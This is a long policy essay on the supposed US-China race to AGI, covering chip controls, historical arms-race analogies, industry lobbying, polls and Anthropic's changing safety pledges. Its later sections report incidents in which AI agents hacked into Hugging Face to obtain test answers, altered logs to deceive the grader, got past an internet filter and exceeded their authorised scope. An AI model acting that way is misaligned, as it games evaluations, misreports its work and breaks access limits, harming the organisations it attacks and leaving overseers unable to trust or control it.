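The figures partly support both of them. A market share of 41 per cent shows that Chinese buyers are switching, but it would have risen even without growth in Chinese production, because Washington had removed the main competitor. Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is a better guide to relative strength, and its decline supports Anthropic's position. Chan himself notes that without the best lithography machines, Chinese chipmakers must print each layer in several passes on older equipment, which ruins many chips and raises the cost of the rest. They hope to increase advanced production from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year within one or two years.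 A prototype of an advanced lithography machine exists in Shenzhen, but commercial use is probably years away.

How much this matters depends on when AGI arrives. If Anthropic is right to expect transformative AI by 2028, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s will come too late to make up for what China loses to the controls now. If AGI takes until 2035, the controls may have helped create the competitor they were meant to hold back, and the US would have lost its leverage too. Advocates of the controls therefore rely on premise 1, that AGI is near, more than they usually admit.

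In autumn 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules for data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Bloomberg then reported unused capacity in the region, and Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed releases for lack of chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The US lead appears to have grown in the same months. This is some evidence that stopping Chinese companies from renting chips works, but American companies were also strengthening their defences against distillation and releasing better models, so it is unclear how much the rental rules contributed.

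### Whether a lead would last

Theft could end a lead overnight, as Aschenbrenner fears. But a country that stole a model would still need chips to run and improve it. With far less compute, it could run fewer copies and fewer experiments, and would probably fall behind again unless it kept stealing.

Distillation is slower and harder to prevent, because companies have to show customers their models' answers. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of using it to extract capabilities from American models, The Korea Times reported. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) notes that China's leaders press laboratories to use domestic hardware but haven't pressed them similarly over how they train their models. Several of the laboratories dispute how much they owe to distillation, and Chan thinks it explains only part of their progress. He credits them with innovations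 of their own, such as a new DeepSeek model design that needs less compute and memory, which Zhipu and other Chinese laboratories have adopted. A developer that learns mainly from a rival's answers can follow closely, which makes a long American lead hard to build, but it will struggle to overtake, since those answers contain only what the rival's model can already do.

Following the leader also takes much less compute than leading. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150. If this pattern continues, a country with 11 times as much compute would reach each level of capability about half a year sooner. Diminishing returns would shrink this lead further, because each extra dollar the leader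 spent on compute would buy a smaller improvement.

China's large number of AI companies makes it harder for the United States to keep its lead. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the United States has three leading frontier companies, while China has dozens of capable ones. If one Chinese company falters, another may catch up. However, the Chinese companies have to divide a limited supply of chips among themselves.

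Anthropic argues that the lead could still widen. A company with more compute can run more experiments, and so finds more ways to make its models efficient. As models improve, they do more of the research on their successors, and the company with the most chips can run the most copies of them. The resulting improvements in algorithms let the company do more with the compute it already has.

A six-month lag might pose no danger to a country today but could put it in serious danger during an intelligence explosion, because the same lag would mean a larger gap in capability. Suppose the frontier advances one point a month on some measure of capability and China is six months behind, so the gap is six points. If AI triples the pace of research in both countries and China still reaches each level six months after the United States, the gap grows to 18 points.

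So far, being first has brought only a temporary advantage. Chinese developers have matched most American models within a year and often charge much less. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable small OpenAI model in five of seven tests. Chan adds that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, so the country with the best model doesn't always have the most users. A lasting advantage would require the self-reinforcing research that Anthropic describes. But Katzke and Futerman argue that the sudden leap that could turn a lead of a few months into dominance is also the development most likely to end in loss of control.

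### Secret programmes and changes of mind

Five-year plans are good evidence about ordinary Chinese policy because ministries and provinces take their priorities and budgets from them. If Beijing ran an AGI campaign through those ministries and provinces, the plans would almost certainly mention it. A programme inside the army or a security agency wouldn't need to appear in any public document. It would still need chips, and a large programme would have to take them from companies that already complain of shortages, which outsiders might notice. A small group working on a stolen model would be much harder to detect.

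Speeches prove little about whether China is racing. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has promised that China will not engage in "unrestrained international competition", which ChinaTalk's Believer dismisses as diplomacy. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, has called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition", which could be a bid for funding. Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative. In 2023, regulators made Baidu wait months for permission to release its chatbot to the general public, while American companies were already selling theirs. A government in a desperate race would be unlikely to do that, although the example is now three years old.

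Beijing could also turn towards AGI before its current plan expires in 2030. Trivium China points out that officials included AI agents in the plan only a few months after agents became popular. ChinaTalk suggests watching for two signs of a turn towards AGI: the government or large investors concentrating resources, and a change in what they say in public. Although intentions can change within months, chip factories take years to build, so an American government that kept watch would probably have some warning of a Chinese race, unless the race began with stolen model weights.

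## Historical comparison: how claims of a race arise and spread

American governments have often had to judge rivals' weapons programmes on little evidence, and they have overestimated some and underestimated others. Critics of a race with China cite the overestimates, such as those of Germany's wartime atomic research and the Soviet missile force of the late 1950s. They also think that a false claim of a race can come true, because a government that prepares for a race gives its rival a reason to join.

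### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* presents the government project mainly as a prediction. Gideon Futerman, who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, responded with *Against Aschenbrenner* in July 2024, a month after it came out. He argues that governments take such extraordinary measures only when someone has convinced them that the nation's survival is at stake, and he reads *Situational Awareness* as an attempt to convince them.

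Futerman relies on securitisation theory, which holds that a declaration of this kind works only if the speaker has some authority and the audience accepts it. He gives the example of a country whose coal plant near the border kills ten of its neighbour's citizens a year through air pollution. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant. If the country instead fired a missile that killed five people, the neighbour would seriously consider bombing the launch site. The number of deaths alone therefore does not determine what governments treat as a security threat.

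Futerman takes his historical evidence from Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar who died in 2023, soon after finishing his doctoral dissertation. A memorial post, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces the dissertation's abstract. Sears asked why states repeatedly fail to act against dangers to all of humanity, and he studied three cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942 to 1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968 to 1972), and AI since 2014. Futerman's summary lists ten cases, including the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming and the loss of biodiversity.

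Sears contrasts two ways of describing such a danger. In one, the technology threatens everybody and the great powers must restrain themselves together; in the other, a rival threatens the nation, which must get ahead. Because no world authority can act for humanity, the outcome depends on the great powers. Sears found that they fail to act together when the national description prevails and fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the common danger. He says three things influence which description prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, how much domestic groups with a stake in the matter can sway the state, and what political leaders believe.

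Futerman then counts words in *Situational Awareness*, finding "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. Of seven uses of "existential", he thinks only one unambiguously refers to the danger AGI poses to humankind, while three refer to an "existential race" with China. These counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasises, but not that the emphasis is wrong, because someone who had correctly identified China as the main danger would write in much the same way.

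Futerman has a better argument against premise 5, the claim that a lead would allow time for safety work. Aschenbrenner wants officials to treat AGI as a matter of national survival so that the country gains a lead, and later to give up part of that lead for safety work. The second step requires officials to abandon the belief that justified the first. People who have spent years treating a Chinese lead as fatal are unlikely to accept a six-month delay when the alignment team asks for one. This objection applies even if the United States gains the large lead Aschenbrenner hopes for.

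Some readers of *Against Aschenbrenner* were not convinced. One answered complaints about Aschenbrenner's style by saying that he had made empirical claims and critics should show they were false. Another doubted that speech was the decisive factor and suggested that military and economic considerations could matter too. The second objection limits the theory, because a model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview would interest the security services even if nobody had written an essay about it. Writers can still influence how early a government takes up the subject and whether it sees AI itself or a rival country as the threat.

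In *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Matthew Rendall summarises a 2026 journal article that builds on Sears and explains why the world still has nuclear weapons. His first reason is the Collingridge dilemma. A society can change a technology most easily while it is new, but by the time everyone sees the harm, too much depends on it. In the 1940s, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, and some wanted a world government. Others did not believe that the bomb threatened all humanity or that it required such drastic measures. By the time the danger was widely recognised, states had come to depend on the weapon, and giving it up had become difficult.

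Rendall's second reason is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but far more destructive. The chance that deterrence will fail soon may be quite low, so each government can leave the problem to the next. He cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought they had a sizeable chance of dying in a nuclear war, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They placed it in the distant future, thought they could do nothing about it, and worried about unemployment instead.

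Rendall says only that the same pattern may apply to AI. If each new generation of models brings large profits and a small risk of catastrophe, taking one more step will always be tempting. His account gives critics a reason to fear that a national AGI project would become permanent, even if Congress set it up as an emergency measure. It gives less support to the hope that better rhetoric would have prevented the nuclear arms race, since Truman was only half persuaded of international control and Rendall writes that Stalin seems never to have considered it.

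### The German bomb

Advocates of a national AGI project borrow the Manhattan Project's name because it succeeded, but critics point out that it began as a race against an opponent who had hardly started. Fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable at first. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The German army set up a uranium programme that year.

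By mid-1942, German officials had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and kept the work small. The Americans didn't know this and expanded their effort enormously. In November 1944 Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the advancing armies, captured the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The Germans had not yet achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team had produced in Chicago two years earlier.

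The discovery did not slow the project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because the reason for his work had disappeared, but almost none of his colleagues followed. He later recalled that many stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, while some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan and others thought the political questions could wait until it was finished. Rotblat also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say as early as March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. That claim rests on one man's memory of a dinner conversation, published four decades later, but the war with Japan and the coming rivalry with Moscow did give officials reasons to continue. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

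In 1941 the Americans could not have known that the German programme would stay small, and holding back would have been a gamble against Hitler, so this history doesn't show that they were wrong to begin. It is stronger evidence against the idea that a project started to beat a rival ends when the rival turns out not to be racing. By 1944 the American project had factories, a huge budget and new uses for its product. An American AGI project might likewise continue after its intelligence officers reported that China had no equivalent, unless Congress had decided beforehand what such a report would change. One difference that favours the advocates is that the United States was still fighting a major war when it learned that Germany was not racing.

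### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The rocket that carried it could also carry a nuclear warhead to North America. In August 1958 US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles ready for use in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. American spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 the official estimate of Soviet launchers had fallen to between 10 and 25. Historians now usually put the true number at four, less than 1 percent of the 500 forecast in 1958.

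Soviet and American claims had both helped to inflate estimates of the Soviet missile force. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates. Intelligence analysts based their estimates of what Soviet industry would probably produce on what it could produce, but Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile.

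The correction came within about three years, but the United States continued its build-up and deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s. The Soviet Union, which had backed down over Cuba in 1962, expanded its own force and overtook the United States in number of intercontinental missiles around the end of the decade. It would have built many of those missiles anyway, but the false gap is still a fair example of the process Futerman describes, because it helped justify American forces that Soviet planners then had to take into account.

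Aschenbrenner's argument that China could catch up partly repeats the analysts' mistake. He points to the electrical capacity China has added and the chips its factories can make, which show what China could do but not whether Beijing will put those resources into one AGI effort. China's scattered data centres show that a country can have the resources without combining them.

The comparison fails in other respects. American officials in 1958 had no Soviet missiles to inspect, whereas anyone can download and test the best Chinese open-weight models. In those tests, Chinese models are months behind American ones, so China's laboratories are real competitors. Beijing has also not boasted about a race to AGI the way Khrushchev boasted about missiles. The main uncertainty today is whether the Chinese state intends to race, which satellite images cannot show.

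### Rivals who really were racing

Other cases favour the advocates, including the Soviet atomic bomb. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one the following month. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt put the American monopoly at roughly four years. Stalin did not need American talk of a race to provoke him. He had begun the work during the war, while the two countries were allies, and spies at Los Alamos had supplied him with the design of the plutonium bomb.

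The hydrogen bomb gives a closer parallel to the choice critics recommend. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government not to develop it, partly in the hope of setting an example. Truman overruled them in January 1950. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to build the Soviet version, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's circle would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have kept working on the bomb. By then Sakharov was a dissident who opposed the arms race, so he had no obvious reason to excuse Truman.

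Biological weapons are the most awkward case for the critics, because Futerman counts them among the partial successes of the approach that puts humanity first. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the two superpowers signed the convention banning them in 1972. In Sears's terms, the great powers had agreed on the danger. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, in violation of the convention, until tens of thousands of people worked in it. The convention provided for no inspections, and the deception lasted about two decades.

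Critics can partly answer that American restraint on biological weapons did not put the United States under Soviet control, because nuclear weapons still protected it and a stockpile of anthrax could not have won the Cold War. If a country could gain dominance by secretly building AGI first, cheating would harm the honest side far more. How worrying the biological weapons case is therefore depends on premise 2, the claim that the first to hold AGI gains a decisive advantage.

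Each side picks the cases that suit it, and a few famous episodes are not enough to establish how often claims of a race are true. Germany in 1944 and the Soviet Union in 1958 are examples of the harm done by believing such a claim for too long, while the Soviet Union in 1949 and 1972 illustrates the harm done by complacency. In all of these cases, direct evidence about the rival mattered most, and a general theory of how governments talk about threats could not have supplied it.

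### Who has said that China is racing

Claims of an AI race are nearly a decade old. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They treated such talk and an actual race as separate sources of risk. They accepted that the talk reflected real changes, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

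Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since returned to the subject in two works from 2026. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This conclusion covers only superintelligence and dominance, so someone can agree with it and still think that China competes hard in ordinary AI. The qualifier "almost" is necessary because the founder of Zhipu also talks about superintelligence and leading the world.

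The other work, "When the Chips Are Down", by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies and their allies have used the claim. Lu's article based on it, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, draws on congressional testimony, advertisements, submissions to government, company contracts, political donations, press reports and interviews with China specialists. It compares what people said about China with what they were asking Washington for.

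In 2017, China set out a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Booz Allen, a consultancy with large defence contracts, and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that called the contest at least as important as the space race. In the same year, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Beijing spent little on its AI megaproject after the 2017 plan, which is consistent with the official's view.

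Military suppliers made similar appeals. Alex Karp of Palantir said that either the United States or its adversaries would "own AI". Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period, and Scale won a $249 million deal.

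The table gives further examples, all from Transformer except the last, which comes from Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

| Year | Who | What they said | What they wanted or stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, to the Senate | Limits on such uses as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones | Lighter regulation, after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal |
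| 2021 | A national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, with many members from the industry | The United States is not prepared for China's progress | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and closer ties with commercial suppliers |
| 2024 | A campaign paid for by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | A Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of compulsory safety tests |
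| 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | The free world's survival is at stake | He soon started a fund, now reportedly over $1.5 billion, that invests in energy, chips and data centres |
| 2025 | OpenAI, advising the Trump administration | American AI must prevail over that of the CCP | Faster building of data centres, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | Jensen Huang of Nvidia | America is better off if China depends on American chips | Permission to sell H20 chips to China |

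OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal, even on copyright, which has no obvious link to national survival.

The USCC's call for a Manhattan Project was a more official version of the claim. The day after the commission's report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely examined the claim's basis in a post titled *China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race*. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely searched the almost 800-page report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it, and no evidence for Helberg's statement. He asked why the commission would leave out such evidence if it had any, though he did not claim to have shown that China was not racing. Helberg has advised Karp and now holds a senior post in the State Department.

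This record is good evidence about motives and opportunities but weaker evidence about influence, because companies that mention China do not always get what they ask for, and Congress might have raised defence spending without their testimony. Lu and her co-authors also selected the examples. A fuller test would check whether, across all the testimony on AI in a given period, witnesses with something to sell described China as more dangerous than other witnesses did.

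### The safety community and the firms

Two groups have spread the claim of a race with China for different purposes, and critics sometimes treat them as one. People close to the AI safety community mostly wanted to slow China down. Today, the firms and investors who most often talk about China want the government to restrict American companies less.

The first group had its greatest influence under President Biden. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo describes how general concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI became concern about China in particular, above all that it would reach AGI first. The first broad export controls on chips followed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Citing reporting by WIRED, Transformer traces the controls to a few officials with links to CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny,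 who had studied existential risk at Oxford and later led RAND.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on catastrophic risks and is now called Coefficient Giving, funded CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. After ChatGPT, three ideas familiar in the safety community became popular in Washington: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive advantage. Together, these ideas turned a trade and technology rivalry into a contest that one side could win permanently.

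None of this proves that the foundation or its grantees wanted a national AGI project. People who saw no way to slow dangerous development everywhere may have supported export controls to slow it somewhere. The controls also cost American chip companies sales, so an ordinary business motive does not explain them. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it shares the safety community's ideas and also gains when its Chinese competitors lack chips.

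Firms can oppose regulation without relying on these ideas about AGI, by arguing that rules slow American companies and that China is close behind. Some of Trump's advisers reject the idea that AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, has called it harmful and "effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy, winning meant that the world runs on American technology. His view allowed chip sales to China that the Biden administration would have blocked.

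Phenomenal World describes the resulting dispute over chip exports. In March 2025, when the administration asked for advice on its AI plan, no large technology company dared to propose giving China access to the best American chips. A few months later, Huang had persuaded Trump to allow sales of the H20, and former security officials were protesting that the decision endangered the US lead. Both camps said they were trying to beat China. If that aim can justify both banning a chip and selling it, it gives a government very little guidance on its own.

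The dispute also shows how little control the safety community had over the idea. Many of its members supported the Californian safety bill, and the bill's opponents used the fear of China against it. Once officials put a lead over China first, they can apply that priority to safety tests as easily as to chips. This recent experience is an argument for Futerman's view. However, the firms might well have used China against regulation anyway, as Zuckerberg did in 2018.

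The race has also become a reason to give companies public support. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes a shift from demands for deregulation to industrial policy, in which the state helps build a favoured industry. It calls the merging of economic and security aims a "critical asset" for American AI firms, because the merger brings them support from their own government and perhaps from others. Phenomenal World adds that politicians benefit too. After much of Biden's social programme failed in Congress, rivalry with China helped him win support for costly industrial spending. Such support for companies may be good policy, but it gives those that depend on it a lasting reason to keep drawing attention to the rivalry.

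Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds the Tarbell Center, where Lu is a resident journalist. Transformer's editor, Hashim, is one of Lu's co-authors on the paper. The article still names Coefficient Giving among those who shaped Biden's policy, so it seems less likely that a wish to protect the funder explains its contents. But it gives more space to companies hostile to regulation, and an author from outside this network might have divided the space differently.

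### Whether an interested claim can still be true

Advocates can reply that their financial interests have no bearing on China, and that people who profit from a warning may still be right. Karp's contracts don't make the Chinese army less interested in AI, and Aschenbrenner's fund may show that he believes his forecast enough to bet on it. Companies can also profit from playing down the threat, as Nvidia would if Washington stopped worrying about Chinese access to chips.

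This reply is logically correct, but an interest is a reason to look for independent evidence. Warnings that China would become a strong competitor have proved right, but claims that the Chinese state was already running an all-out race to AGI have not found support, in 2017 or since. Rendall and colleagues suspect that some advocates believe what they say and that others may be deliberately inflating the threat. They compare the technology lobby with earlier groups that had privileged information and a stake in competitive policies, and that exaggerated foreign dangers. The Air Force of the 1950s fits this description well. Outsiders can check claims about AI more easily than voters in 1960 could check claims about the number of Soviet missiles, though Beijing's secret plans remain as hard to discover as ever.

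The claim that talk of a race helps cause one can also be tested. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) collects essays against the image of a two-sided, winner-takes-all contest. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, its contributors think the image's accuracy matters less than its power to bring such a contest about. If that power were strong, nine years of such talk should have pushed Beijing into a race by now. But in its current five-year plan, Beijing still only tells officials to "explore" paths to general AI.

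There is some evidence of a weaker effect. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this opening sentence made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is slight evidence, but American rhetoric could plausibly weaken Chinese caution in this way. The effect on American policy is much better documented, from the export controls to the campaign against the Californian bill.

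### What voters say when pollsters mention China

Politicians who invoke the race often assume that the public would not forgive them for falling behind. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for more caution on AI, asked voters whether they preferred a careful, controlled approach that kept dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the careful approach.

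A second question in the poll mentioned China directly. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to keep any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and strict testing. Only 23 per cent wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage.

The wording favored cautious answers. The first question included protection from terrorists and adversaries in the option to go slowly, so respondents could choose caution for national security reasons. The second assumed that the United States would keep its lead while enforcing the restrictions. Neither asked whether people would accept slower American development if China then moved ahead.

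Gallup put the trade-off more plainly in a spring 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against its rivals. Eighty per cent of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed with fewer rules. The result is more credible because Schmidt's group had no obvious reason to want it, but the question did not mention China. A pollster could measure how much the fear of China reduces support for safety rules by asking half of a sample the original question and the other half a version in which China takes the lead.

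## Whether a lead has been used for safety

Most of Gallup's respondents were willing to accept slower AI development in return for safety rules. Premise 5, the claim that a lead gives time for safety, also requires company heads and officials to be willing to slow down when they are ahead and have something to lose by stopping. American developers have led Chinese ones since at least 2023, so their conduct is already a partial test.

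When a leading developer gives up part of its lead to delay something for safety, that is evidence for the claim that a lead would be used for safety. The evidence is stronger if nothing forced the delay, if the developer used the time to make its models safer, and if outsiders could check both. The strongest evidence would be developers showing more restraint as their lead grew and less as rivals got closer. Evidence against the claim includes a leader missing its own safety standard and carrying on, or citing a trailing rival as its reason for not slowing down.

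A company's lead over its American rivals matters as well as the national lead over China. Amodei estimates that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company that stops alone therefore loses ground to other American companies long before a Chinese company catches up. If it slows down anyway, it does so without the comfortable lead that advocates consider necessary.

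### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of rules for matching safeguards to the capabilities of its models. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development of more powerful models if suitable safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. The new version makes recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following them. Instead, it has adopted some "competitor-contingent commitments", which apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

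*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, sets out Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy. Anthropic argues that if it slowed down to add safeguards while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also says the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

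The condition Semafor described turns premise 5 into company policy, because it allows a pause only when the company is well ahead. But Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones through the end of 2025, and Anthropic still dropped the pledge, probably because its nearest competitors were American.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably committed itself. A critic replied under the same piece that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Anthropic made only minor clarifications in April, and a later copy of the policy keeps the conditional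 wording.

The pledge lasted until keeping it seemed to require a sacrifice, which is when a promise to pause is supposed to matter. A government that promised to use its lead for safety could revise its promise in the same way.

### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic dropped a written commitment in February, but that month it also began holding back a product. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said in October that the company had Mythos-class models by February but did not release them to the general public until June, while it strengthened its safeguards against hacking. Until then, only selected cyber defenders had access. He thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

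This episode fits premise 5 better than any other in the record. In October, Anthropic said that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. Going by these dates, Anthropic had this ability for at most eight months before a Chinese developer came close, and it spent about four of those months preparing safeguards while defenders used the model. This delay came before the summer's incidents, so they cannot explain it.

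Two things weaken the example. First, Amodei gave this account while defending his company against Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, and he chose the nine decisions on his list himself. Second, a company that withholds a model from customers can still let its own researchers use it, so a late release may cost a lot of revenue while hardly slowing the development of the next model.

Anthropic also pays for safeguards against biological weapons, which account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models, Amodei wrote in an essay covered in Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026). He told Calvin that rivals sometimes use the strictness of these safeguards as a selling point against Anthropic. The company has borne this cost since mid-2025 in a close commercial race. Modest precautions evidently do not require a large lead, but it is unclear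 what Anthropic would do about expensive ones.

### The pauses that followed incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well an unreleased model could exploit software vulnerabilities. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says the AI agents began communicating through a software repository shared by their test environments. They then worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they expected to find some of the test answers. They also altered the records of their activity to trick the automated grader. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

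Both companies then stopped some work. The August entries below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and the September entries come from the Press Trust of India and Reuters. Reinforcement learning is the training stage in which developers reward a model for successful behaviour.

| When | Company | What it stopped | What came before |
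|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for deployment, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | External hacking tests; riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models' break-ins |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | All other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | An agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot |
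| September 2026 | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

The Associated Press instead linked OpenAI's September pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. In either case, the company paused because its systems had done something it had not authorised. An agent that breaks into other organisations exposes its developer to lawsuits and investigations, so even a company that cared only about profit would have had reasons to pause.

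These pauses count against one part of the advocates' case. Situational Awareness predicts that developers in a tight race will be "forced to throw any caution by the wayside", but OpenAI paused during a tight race with Anthropic. However, OpenAI lost only weeks, and the danger was already visible. Aschenbrenner is mainly worried about a developer that has to stop for much longer, on only a suspicion of danger, while a rival catches up.

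### Amodei's call to slow down, and what he wants for China

Amodei had called for a general slowdown on 12 September, eight days before OpenAI's chatbot incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that the Hugging Face attack convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work now could greatly reduce the risk.

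Amodei proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would not have to sacrifice the US lead.

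Amodei's advice on China mostly matches Anthropic's May paper. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei wants no sales of advanced chips or chip-making tools to Chinese buyers, and wants action against smuggling and the renting of chips abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants measures against distillation and model theft, and that he believes a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies.

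This applies the entente strategy to a new problem. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the lead was meant for military superiority, but it would now be used partly to allow more caution. Amodei had already argued in January that restricting chip sales would give democracies a "buffer" for building AI more carefully. Anthropic's May paper instead emphasized not squandering the advantage. The September essay also goes further towards negotiation, describing four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

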